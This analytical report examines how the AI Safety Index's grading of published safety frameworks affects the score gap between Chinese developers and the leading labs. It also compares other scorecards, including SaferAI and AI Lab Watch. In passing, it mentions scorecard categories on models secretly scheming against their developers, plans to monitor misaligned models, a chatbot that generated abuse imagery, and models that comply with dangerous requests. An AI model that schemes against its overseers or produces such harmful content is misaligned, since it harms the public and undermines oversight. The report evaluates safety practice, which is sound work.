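- **Promises (13 indicators)** are documents or signatures that set out what a company will do or what it stands for. They include the four framework indicators, the strategy for existential safety, company structure, two indicators on whistleblowing policy, the specification of how models should behave, and plans for reporting serious incidents. The other three are signatures on the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.
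- **Records (20 indicators)** are evidence of what a company has done or disclosed. All six Risk Assessment indicators belong here, as do safety research, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
- **Measurements (4 indicators)** are results from safety benchmarks that test how the models behave.

| Domain | Promises | Records | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
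| Current Harms | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 20 | 4 |

Eight of these placements are debatable. Among the indicators classed as promises, a company's legal structure is already in force, a behaviour specification describes models in use, and signing a statement is an act as well as a position. The indicator on incident reporting covers both commitments and track records. Among those classed as records, the indicators on user privacy, military use and internal monitoring rest partly on stated policies, and the one on past incidents could count as a measurement of how models behave in the real world. The number of promises ranges from 9 to 16, depending on these choices.

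With equal weights inside each domain, promises would make up about 42% of the overall score, records 51% and measurements 7%. Frameworks provide 17 of those 42 percentage points. A Chinese company that published an excellent framework would thus directly address less than half of what the index awards for promises. (Whether the framework would also improve its records is a separate question.)

The figure for measurements is only 7%. Researchers can benchmark a public model without its developer's help, but most of the records depend on what the company chooses to disclose. A company that publishes little can therefore lose marks across most of the index, not just for lacking a framework.

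### SaferAI scores only the framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied SaferAI's method to twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company doesn't mention a practice to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they fixed the weights in advance. Each of the four dimensions counts for 25%, and its components match the 13 rows on the index's sheet:

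| Dimension | Weights within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance 35%, thresholds 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, board oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

Fixed weights make it possible to work out what a single promise is worth. A policy to halt development when safeguards fall short makes up 20% of the thresholds component, which makes up 65% of a dimension that counts for a quarter of the total. The halt policy is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25% of the overall score. Anthropic got half marks for its policy and so earned about 1.6 points. (The study used an older version of Anthropic's framework than the Summer 2026 index did.)

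Overall scores ran from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately high, since SaferAI adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" also scores lower than "we will".

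SaferAI's study doesn't score companies without a published framework. It leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. It also leaves out six companies that had signed the commitments but not published a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Under the scoring rules, a missing framework would presumably have earned 0% on every criterion. Leaving these companies out avoids treating an unpublished policy as proof of bad practice, but the results can't be used to measure how far behind the Chinese companies are.

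SaferAI's earlier ratings, from 2024, used all public documents, including research papers and model cards. The researchers narrowed the evidence to frameworks because a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. As a result, companies can get no credit for real work. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in a 2022 paper, but it scored 0% for identifying unknown risks because its framework didn't commit to such testing.

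Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good internal practices and sparse documents could score below one with worse practices and clearer documents. The ranking suggests that the writing matters a lot. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

### AI Lab Watch has no category for frameworks

Stein-Perlman's scorecard gives no separate marks for a framework. AI Lab Watch has seven weighted categories, most of them about what companies do:

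| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against their developers) | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% |
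| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 1% |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer on the scorecard, came last of seven companies in July 2025. It scored 26 points below Anthropic, with about 12 of those points coming from risk assessment and about 8 from safety research. The scorecard gives no separate marks for a published safety framework, so DeepSeek's last place weakens the idea that its low grades on the AI Safety Index are mainly due to how that index treats frameworks.

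Some companies with published frameworks scored almost as low as DeepSeek on AI Lab Watch. Meta scored 5% and Microsoft 3%, far below Google DeepMind's 21%. In SaferAI's study, however, Meta scored 21% and Microsoft 18%, close to Google DeepMind's 20%. A respectable framework evidently does not guarantee the kind of testing and research that Stein-Perlman rewards.

Stein-Perlman worked from public information, so here too DeepSeek could have lost marks for not disclosing its practices. The weights are one person's judgement of what matters most, and a reader who commented on Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 50% or 100% was supposed to mean. The ranking is also out of date, because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

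## How far does the gap shrink when the framework grade is changed?

If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had scored as well on frameworks as the leading three companies, and no other grade had changed, the gap would have been 24% smaller in Winter 2025 and about 19% smaller in Summer 2026. Removing the Safety Frameworks domain from the AI Safety Index would have shrunk the gap by 9% in Winter 2025 and about 3% in Summer 2026. The domain has more influence on the order of the companies below the leading three, because their overall scores are close together.

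These calculations are this report's own and use the published grades. They keep the other five domain grades fixed, so they leave out any indirect effect of lacking a framework. The index's methodology chapters don't describe any test of how much the results depend on the choice of domains or weights, though such tests are normal for this kind of index. Rescorings by outsiders are also hard to find. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, includes an audit that drops one indicator at a time and records how the ranks change. The audit also replaces that index's three pillar weights (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3) with equal ones and tries a different kind of average. These choices mattered for only a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking.

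### The scores behind the letters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the full report on the Winter 2025 edition, gives every domain score to two decimal places. For all eight companies, the average of the six domain scores matches the published overall score, apart from rounding in the last digit. Anthropic's domain scores, for example, are 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67, its overall score.

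The institute rounds decimal scores down to get domain letters, and all 48 letters in the Winter 2025 edition fit that rule. For instance, DeepSeek's 1.67 for Current Harms became a D+, although it was just short of a C- (1.7). Rounding down matters most for an F. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 0.55 for Safety Frameworks, and Z.ai scored 0.88, so counting an F as zero makes the Chinese companies look worse than the reviewers judged them to be. If the letters were used instead of the decimal scores, Safety Frameworks would account for 26% of the Winter 2025 gap instead of 24%.

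For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains, so the domain scores here are estimates. Each letter limits a score to a band, and each company's six scores must add up to six times its overall score. The lowest scores that Z.ai's letters allow add up to 3.4, but its overall score of 0.88 implies a total of about 5.28. Each domain receives a share of the remaining 1.88 points in proportion to the width of its band, so an F receives more than a C-.

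For the Winter 2025 letter grades, this method estimates every domain's share of the gap to within two percentage points of the correct value. The true Summer 2026 scores could still be anywhere in their bands, so each estimate comes with the full range that the letter grades and overall scores allow.

### Each domain's share of the gap

A domain's share of the gap comes from three steps. Subtract the Chinese companies' average in the domain from the leading three's average, divide by six because the domain is a sixth of the overall score, and divide the result by the gap. For Safety Frameworks in Winter 2025:

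(2.55 − 0.66) ÷ 6 = 0.315 points

0.315 ÷ 1.316 = 24%

(The gap is 1.316 when calculated from the domain scores. The rounded overall scores give 1.31.)

| Domain | Difference between the groups, Winter 2025 | Points of the overall gap, Winter 2025 | Share of the gap, Winter 2025 | Estimated share, Summer 2026 (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.79 | 0.30 | 23% | 22% (17–28%) |
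| Current Harms | 0.73 | 0.12 | 9% | 9% (6–12%) |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.89 | 0.32 | 24% | 19% (15–23%) |
| Existential Safety | 1.01 | 0.17 | 13% | 10% (5–17%) |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.20 | 0.20 | 15% | 19% (15–24%) |
| Information Sharing | 1.27 | 0.21 | 16% | 21% (18–25%) |
| Total | 7.90 | 1.32 | 100% | 100% |

Safety Frameworks contributed the most to the gap in Winter 2025, by a small margin. In Summer 2026, Risk Assessment probably contributed the most, with Information Sharing close behind. The ranges overlap too much to be sure of the order.

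If all six domains contributed equally, each would account for 17% of the gap. Safety Frameworks' share was well above that in Winter 2025 and probably slightly above it in Summer 2026. The Chinese companies lost more points for missing frameworks than they did in an average domain, but they also trailed in every other domain.

The number of points that Safety Frameworks adds to the gap has changed little between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also gives decimal scores, and both Chinese companies in that edition, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, got exactly zero for Safety Frameworks. The leading three companies averaged 1.88. The domain therefore contributed 0.31 points to a gap of 1.67, or 19%. It contributed 0.32 points in Winter 2025 and an estimated 0.30 in Summer 2026. The percentage rose in Winter 2025 mainly because the rest of the gap was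 smaller.

Frameworks also did not drive the gap's 0.26-point growth between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Information Sharing and Governance & Accountability together probably contributed about 0.22 points, and Risk Assessment about 0.05. The contribution of Safety Frameworks probably fell slightly. These figures are differences between estimates, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

The reviewers' leniency towards companies without a framework affects the result more than rounding does. If every reviewer had given all three Chinese companies a zero for Safety Frameworks in Winter 2025, the gap would have been 1.43 points, and Safety Frameworks would have accounted for 30% of it. That is the largest direct effect a missing framework could have had, given the leading three companies' grades.

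### Why removing the domain changes so little

Removing Safety Frameworks from the Winter 2025 index shrinks the gap from 1.32 to 1.20 points, or by 9%. This is much less than the domain's 24% share of the gap, because each of the other five domains then counts for a fifth of the overall score instead of a sixth. The extra weight raises their combined contribution to the gap from 1.00 to 1.20 points.

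The general rule for six equally weighted domains is:

proportion by which the gap shrinks = (6 × share − 1) ÷ 5

A domain with exactly a sixth of the gap can disappear without changing it. If a domain has less than a sixth, removing it makes the gap larger. Here is what happens in Winter 2025 when each domain is left out in turn:

| Domain left out | Remaining gap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 1.20 | −9% |
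| Risk Assessment | 1.22 | −7% |
| Information Sharing | 1.32 | +1% |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.34 | +2% |
| Existential Safety | 1.38 | +5% |
| Current Harms | 1.43 | +9% |

No single domain accounts for the gap. Without the three domains that the Future of Life Institute singled out (Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing), the gap is still 0.98 points, three-quarters of the original.

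Removing Safety Frameworks from the Summer 2026 grades shrinks the gap from 1.58 to about 1.54 points. The possible range is 1.45 to 1.61, so the removal might instead widen the gap slightly.

Removing the framework domain shows how the index would look if the Future of Life Institute stopped grading frameworks, which matters to readers who think a published document is the wrong thing to grade. The domain's share of the gap shows how much smaller the gap would be if the Chinese companies had matched the leading three on frameworks. The share is the better measure of how much the missing documents explain, because removing the domain gives the other five more weight, which publishing a framework would not do.

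### What a published framework would have earned

How much a company gains by publishing a framework depends on the framework's grade. The table replaces the three Chinese companies' Winter 2025 framework scores with xAI's score (1.50), the average for the three leading companies (2.55), and an A+ (4.3).

| Company | Published overall score | With xAI's framework score | With the leading three's average | With an A+ |
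|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Remaining gap | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With frameworks as good as those of the three leading companies, all three Chinese companies would have got a D+ overall, up from a D for Z.ai and DeepSeek and a D- for Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, the best of them, would still have been 0.68 points behind Google DeepMind. Even if their frameworks had been far better than Anthropic's and earned an A+, all three would still have got a D+ overall, and the gap would have shrunk by 46%.

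A first framework is unlikely to match the best existing ones. xAI and Meta had both published frameworks by Winter 2025 but scored 1.50 and 1.62 in the domain, about a full grade point below the leading three. SaferAI's scores, which Stelling and colleagues published, varied even more, with the highest more than four times the lowest. xAI's score is therefore a more realistic guide to what a basic Chinese framework would have earned, and that score would have reduced the Winter 2025 gap by 11%.

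The likely gains were even smaller in Summer 2026, when xAI's framework got a D. If every letter is counted at the bottom of its band, raising the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud from D- to D adds 0.05 points to each company's overall score. Raising DeepSeek's from F to D adds 0.17 and brings its overall score to 0.64, still an F. On the most generous reading of the letters, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud gain 0.10 each and DeepSeek gains 0.22. Even then, none of the three would get a better overall letter, and the gap would probably shrink by only about 5%.

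If Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had received the average framework score of the three leading developers in Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each have scored about 1.14 overall, a D, and DeepSeek about 0.83, a D-. These grades would be the same wherever the true scores lie in their bands.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much DeepSeek's December 2026 policy could have helped if DeepSeek had published it before the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. DeepSeek needed 0.23 more points overall to rise above an F, or 1.38 more points in the Safety Frameworks domain. Its F in that domain could represent any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so the policy would have needed a grade somewhere between a D+ and a C. xAI's D would not have been enough, but Meta's C- might have been. It is unknown how the reviewers would have graded DeepSeek's policy, though its lack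 of fixed numerical limits might have counted against it.

### The order of the companies

Five companies scored within 0.2 points of each other in Winter 2025, far below Google DeepMind's 2.08. A small change to the formula can therefore reorder them, even if it hardly affects their distance from the top three.

| Company | Published score | Score without Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 1.11 |
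| Z.ai | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 1.06 |

Without the framework domain, Z.ai rises to fourth place, DeepSeek ties with xAI, and Meta falls from sixth place to last. Meta ranked above DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025 because of its framework grade, as both companies did better than Meta on the other five domains combined. If the three Chinese companies had frameworks as good as those of the top three companies, they would have placed fourth, fifth and sixth.

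Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In Winter 2025, a domain score required grades from at least three reviewers. If only three graded a domain, one of them could move a company's overall score by about 0.06 points by giving it a C instead of a D. xAI and Z.ai are about that far apart both before and after the framework domain is removed. Meta's fall below DeepSeek is more convincing because it leaves a gap of 0.12 points.

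The ranking was less sensitive in Summer 2026. Meta was well ahead in fourth place at 1.32, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were above xAI. Removing the framework domain would not have changed the first four places or Mistral's last place, whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, only 0.01 apart, could have swapped places. DeepSeek could have passed xAI only if DeepSeek's framework score was close to zero and xAI's was close to 1.3, which are nearly opposite ends of the possible range.

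With framework grades as high as those of the three leading developers, DeepSeek would have ranked above xAI in Summer 2026, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still have ranked below Meta. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* audit found the same pattern in countries' scores, where the choice of formula mattered most in the middle of the ranking because the scores there were close together.

### How heavy would the domain have to be?

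The equal weights are the Future of Life Institute's choice, and someone who considers frameworks especially important could reasonably give them more. Suppose the Safety Frameworks domain has a weight of *w* and the other five share the rest equally. The domain accounts for half the gap when:

*w* × (difference in Safety Frameworks) = (1 − *w*) × (average difference in the other five domains)

In Winter 2025 the difference in Safety Frameworks was 1.89 points, and the average difference in the other domains was 1.20. The break-even weight is 1.20 ÷ (1.20 + 1.89), or 39%. At that weight, frameworks would count more than three times as much as any other domain, and the overall gap would grow to 1.47 points. For Summer 2026 the break-even weight is about 46%, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

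A weight of that size would be unusual for an index that covers more than frameworks. The heaviest category on AI Lab Watch was risk assessment, at 27%. If the AI Safety Index gave Safety Frameworks the same weight, the domain would account for 37% of the Winter 2025 gap and about 30% of the Summer 2026 gap.

A different kind of average could change the scores more than any of these weights. The country index's audit also included a geometric average, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, so a zero in one area makes the overall score zero. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both scored 0.00 for Existential Safety in Winter 2025, so a geometric average would have given them zero overall, however good a framework they had published.

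## Does publishing a framework raise a company's other grades?

Publishing a framework may raise a company's other grades a little, but the AI Safety Index contains no good evidence of a large effect. If missing frameworks caused the entire difference in both Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment, they would account for 47% of the gap in Winter 2025 and about 41% in Summer 2026. Those figures are too high, because a company can test its models without a framework. Meta and xAI have published frameworks, yet in Winter 2025 they scored slightly lower on average than the three Chinese companies in the five domains other than Safety Frameworks.

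### Where frameworks appear in the other domains

Frameworks also serve as evidence in four other domains. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grading sheets, eight of the 33 indicators outside the Safety Frameworks domain draw on them:

| Domain | Indicators that draw on frameworks | How a framework enters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2 of 6 | Companies report test results as decisions under their framework |
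| Existential Safety | 2 of 4 | Frameworks supply pause commitments and plans for monitoring models used inside the company |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 of 4 | Whistleblowing policies can protect staff who report breaches of the framework |
| Information Sharing | 2 of 10 | The Seoul commitments include a promise to publish one, and some frameworks promise to report incidents |
| Current Harms | 0 of 9 | None of the indicators asks about frameworks |

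The link is easiest to see in Risk Assessment. The sheet on dangerous capabilities covers five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. Most entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta open with a "Safety Framework Decision", which gives the threshold the company thinks its model has reached, and then list the tests behind that decision. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical for biology. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them.

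DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "Not Mentioned" in all five areas. Z.ai's entries contain slightly more information. It released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests. It also published a score on a hacking benchmark, which the institute's staff noted was unrelated to risk assessment.

A framework may prompt a company to run and publish such tests, but reviewers are supposed to grade the tests themselves. The domain's definition excludes "stated commitments", and its grading scale doesn't mention frameworks. A company with thorough, independently reviewed tests could get an A without a framework.

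In Existential Safety, the indicator on internal monitoring measures whether companies have concrete plans "tied to specific capability thresholds", which favours companies with frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of any model that reaches High for cyberattacks. A framework can also count against a company in this domain if the company later weakens its promises, a risk that companies without a framework don't face. Under existential safety strategy, the institute records that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that Google DeepMind's wording went from "would put on hold" to "may involve" a hold, and then to no commitment.

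Anthropic's whistleblowing policy came directly from its framework. It covers reports that the company has failed to comply with the framework, and it scored 5.7 out of 10 for quality, the highest of the nine companies. Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4) scored almost as well with broader policies. Only one of the 29 items in that quality score explicitly gives credit for protecting people who report breaches of a framework, and a policy that protects reports about other public safety commitments might also get that credit. xAI has a framework but got zero on that item.

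Information Sharing is the domain that comes closest to penalizing a company twice for the same missing framework. One of its indicators covers whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and whether it then published its framework. The institute says this indicator "directly correlates" with the Safety Frameworks domain. If all ten indicators count equally, going from F to A+ on this one raises the overall score by only 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60). The indicator on incident reporting also draws on frameworks, but having one doesn't guarantee a good entry. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. The institute also tried to limit double counting by excluding frameworks from the indicator on how openly companies discuss extreme risks.

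### How large could the indirect effect be?

The table shows several ways to calculate an upper bound by blaming missing frameworks for everything they could plausibly affect. The estimates that count single indicators assume that all indicators in a domain have equal weight and contribute equally to the difference between the leading three and the Chinese companies.

| What missing frameworks are assumed to explain | Share of the gap, Winter 2025 | Estimated share, Summer 2026 |
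|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks only | 24% | 19% |
| Safety Frameworks and all of Risk Assessment | 47% | 41% |
| Safety Frameworks and the eight linked indicators | 49% | 45% |
| Safety Frameworks, all of Risk Assessment and the six linked indicators elsewhere | 64% | 60% |

On the published letter grades, the Summer 2026 figure of 41% could be anywhere from 32% to 50%. (Counting each letter at the bottom of its band gives 44%.)

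The strong form of the explanation holds only if missing frameworks account for more than half of the gap, and their share clearly exceeds half only in the last row. That row is right only if publishing a framework would have brought Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud level with the leading three on every part of Risk Assessment, including external testing and bug bounties. It would also have had to help them catch up on whistleblowing policy, internal monitoring and incident reporting.

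### Testing without a framework

Even the 41% for Summer 2026 rests on too strong an assumption, as the six Risk Assessment indicators show. Two of them hardly separate the companies, because none of the nine had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations or run a human uplift trial (an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm) on its flagship model. The difference therefore comes mostly from the other four: tests for dangerous capabilities, the methods used to draw those capabilities out, external testing before release, and bug bounties.

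Only the tests and their methods are closely linked to frameworks. A company can pay outsiders to find flaws without having defined which risks are unacceptable. Meta, for example, started its AI bug bounty in 2023, about two years before its first framework. If frameworks account for half of the Risk Assessment difference, the combined share for Summer 2026 falls from 41% to about 30%.

Z.ai's history also suggests that the Risk Assessment grade depends on testing. In Winter 2025, Z.ai had no framework but got a D+ for Risk Assessment, while Meta and xAI, which had frameworks, got a D. The Future of Life Institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. In the next survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing before release, and its grade dropped to an F. The reviewers' confidential notes might give other reasons for the drop, but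 the lack of a framework can't explain it, because Z.ai had none in either edition.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a company needs some experience of testing before it can write a useful threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, judges how close its models are to its cyberattack threshold partly by their performance on 50 hacking challenges, which it developed with a third party. Without such tests, the threshold would be of little use. A company that already runs a testing programme can write a framework fairly easily, and it will then look as if the framework led to the tests.

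xAI shows what a framework looks like without much of a programme behind it. Its framework has numerical thresholds, but the model card for Grok 4.1 didn't assign the model to any risk tier, and it had no results on automated AI research. Reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and gave xAI a D- for Risk Assessment. A Chinese company that published a framework and changed nothing else might get a similar grade.

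Large safety teams could explain both the frameworks and the better grades. The institute keeps a list of technical safety research that companies have published since 2023. By the end of May 2026, it had 46 entries for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI and nine for Meta. Alibaba Cloud had four, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral had none. The people who do this research can also design tests, advise on thresholds and fill in model cards, and Z.ai would not gain such a team by publishing a framework.

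### Meta and xAI after publication

The best test would compare a company's other grades before and after it published a framework. Only Meta and xAI allow that comparison. In February 2025, between the first and second editions of the index, Meta published its first framework and xAI published a draft.

Meta's overall score rose from 0.65 in December 2024 to 1.06 in Summer 2025, and xAI's rose from 0.75 to 1.23. If reviewers rated the two companies' frameworks about as highly in Summer 2025 as they did in Winter 2025, the Safety Frameworks domain accounted for up to 0.27 points of Meta's rise and 0.25 of xAI's. That leaves roughly 0.14 and 0.23 points for everything else, including any indirect effect of the frameworks on other grades.

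But Meta and xAI, the two new publishers, gained 0.41 and 0.48, while the leading three, which already had frameworks in December 2024, gained an average of 0.50 over the same period. The index also changed, from 42 indicators in the first edition, according to UNU (the United Nations University), to 35 in Winter 2025. Meta and xAI did do better than Zhipu AI, which published no framework and fell from 1.11 to 0.62, but a comparison with one company is weak evidence.

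Meta's and xAI's grades moved in opposite directions between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The table shows both companies' grades for those editions, along with Mistral's grades from its first appearance.

| Domain | Meta | xAI | Mistral (Summer 2026 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D → D+ | D → D- | F |
| Current Harms | D+ → D- | F → F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ → C- | D+ → D | F |
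| Existential Safety | F → F | F → F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D → D+ | D → F | F |
| Information Sharing | D- → D+ | C → D | D- |
| Overall grade | D → D+ | D → F | F |
| Overall score | 1.10 → 1.32 | 1.17 → 0.65 | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of the Winter 2025 findings, credits Meta's earlier framework with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but criticises it for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and leaving decision-making authority unclear. In April 2026 Meta published a fuller version that added loss of control as a risk and named the executives responsible, but replaced the rule to stop development at the highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations".

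Meta's new framework directly added little to its overall score. Its score in the framework domain rose from 1.62 to between 1.7 and just under 2.0, which added at most 0.06 points overall. Meta's overall score rose by 0.22, so at least 0.16 came from the other domains.

Some of that could be an indirect effect. Meta's new framework commits it to publish a "preparedness report" with each major release, describing the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Its report on Muse Spark fills most of Meta's column in the Risk Assessment sheet. This is the clearest example in the index of a framework that commits a company to publish evidence reviewers reward under another grade. But Meta's Risk Assessment grade only rose from a D to a D+, which added less than 0.12 points to its overall score.

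Meta's Information Sharing grade rose more, from a D- to a D+, but the framework is a less likely cause of that improvement. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 after ignoring it in 2025. Reviewers also noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. The new leaders could be responsible for the better framework, the fuller test report and the survey answers.

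xAI had a framework throughout and still lost 0.52 points. Its lower grade for the framework accounts for less than 0.09 of that. It failed to answer the survey for the first time, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual abuse images of children on a large scale.

Survey participation predicts both changes better than the frameworks do. Meta started answering the survey and rose, while xAI stopped and fell. Answering is one of the Information Sharing indicators, and reviewers use the answers as evidence in other domains. For example, much of what they knew about Meta's whistleblowing policy came from the survey. Two companies are too few to show that the survey caused either change, but xAI kept its framework throughout, so the framework is a poor explanation for its fall.

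### Companies with and without frameworks

Comparing Meta and xAI with the companies that had no framework gives a rough estimate of the indirect effect. The leading three are a poor comparison because they differ in many other ways. In Winter 2025, Meta and xAI averaged 1.05 across the five domains other than Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud averaged 1.11, so this comparison shows no benefit.

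In Summer 2026, Meta and xAI averaged about 0.88 in those five domains, and the four companies without frameworks averaged about 0.65. If frameworks caused that whole difference, giving them to the three Chinese companies would have closed another 12% of the gap, on top of the 19% from the Safety Frameworks domain. The 12% depends entirely on Meta's grades, because xAI averaged less than 0.6, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each averaged almost 0.9 without frameworks.

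One pattern in Summer 2026 suggests an indirect effect. All five companies with frameworks got better than an F in Risk Assessment, and all four without one got an F. However, grades among the five ranged from xAI's D- to a C+. Most of the leading three's advantage over the Chinese companies was also an advantage over xAI, which also had a framework, so publishing one can't by itself explain most of that advantage. Publishing a better framework, or the work behind it, still could.

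### Mistral and Alibaba Cloud

Mistral, a Western company with no framework, came last, but this gives the explanation only limited support. Mistral also failed Current Harms, where no indicator covers frameworks and where reviewers noted its weak results on safety benchmarks. If it had published a framework as good as the average of the leading three, with no other change, it would have scored at most about 0.74, still below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no frameworks either.

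Alibaba Cloud's Safety Frameworks grade rose from an F to a D- even though the company published nothing, which shows how much a grade can change without a new publication. The rise was a gain of between 0.15 and 0.45 points in the domain. Meta gained between 0.08 and 0.38 points from a new version of its framework, which may be less than Alibaba Cloud gained.

Alibaba Cloud's Risk Assessment grade fell over the same period, so the two grades don't always move together.

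### What else changed between the editions

The change of panel alone could have produced differences this large. If a domain has three graders and someone a full letter stricter replaces one of them, the domain score falls by a third of a point, about as much as the largest possible rise in Meta's framework score.

The two indicators added to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use, gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D-, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Without the new indicators, Meta might have risen more overall, and the case for an indirect effect might have looked stronger than it should.

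The models being graded also changed. Risk Assessment covers a company's current flagship, so a company can lose marks for documenting its latest release less thoroughly than the one before. For example, Anthropic had run uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, the model graded in Summer 2026. Its framework was still in force, so having a framework did not determine how much testing each model got.

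These few cases can rule out only the simplest claims. xAI shows that a framework is not enough to keep a company's other grades up, and Z.ai's D+ for Risk Assessment in Winter 2025 shows that a company without a framework can outscore some that have one. Neither case rules out a modest benefit, especially for a company that uses its framework to organise testing and then publishes the results, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

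DeepSeek's December 2026 policy will allow another test if the next edition of the index again covers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the other two still have no framework. If publishing a framework indirectly raises other grades, DeepSeek's grades in Risk Assessment and the other linked domains should rise relative to theirs. Such a rise wouldn't necessarily show an indirect effect, because reviewers could reward the outside risk assessment that DeepSeek commissioned whether or not the policy existed.

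## Do Chinese developers have safeguards that the missing document hides?

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have safeguards not set out in a framework, but published tests don't suggest that these match those of the leading three. Testers outside China found that models from Z.ai and DeepSeek help with dangerous requests more readily than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So a missing framework has been a fair sign of weaker protection for cyberattacks and biology. It is a worse guide to everyday harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got almost the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Summer 2026.

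If Chinese developers' safeguards were as good as those of the leading three companies, the AI Safety Index would be marking companies down for missing paperwork, and its framework criterion would mislead readers. The missing document is an accurate sign if their safeguards are weaker. The relevant evidence is whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities before release, whether its models refuse harmful requests, whether those refusals withstand attempts to get around them, and who can get access to the model.

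Most of the evidence is about Z.ai, and much of it concerns models released after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The reviewers could not have used the evidence on those models, but it can show whether the low grades were broadly right.

### Testing before release

Z.ai tests for at least one dangerous capability, the ability to find or exploit software flaws. Three of the 16 benchmarks in its model card for GLM-5.3, the flagship model it launched in August 2026, measure this. On one of them, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

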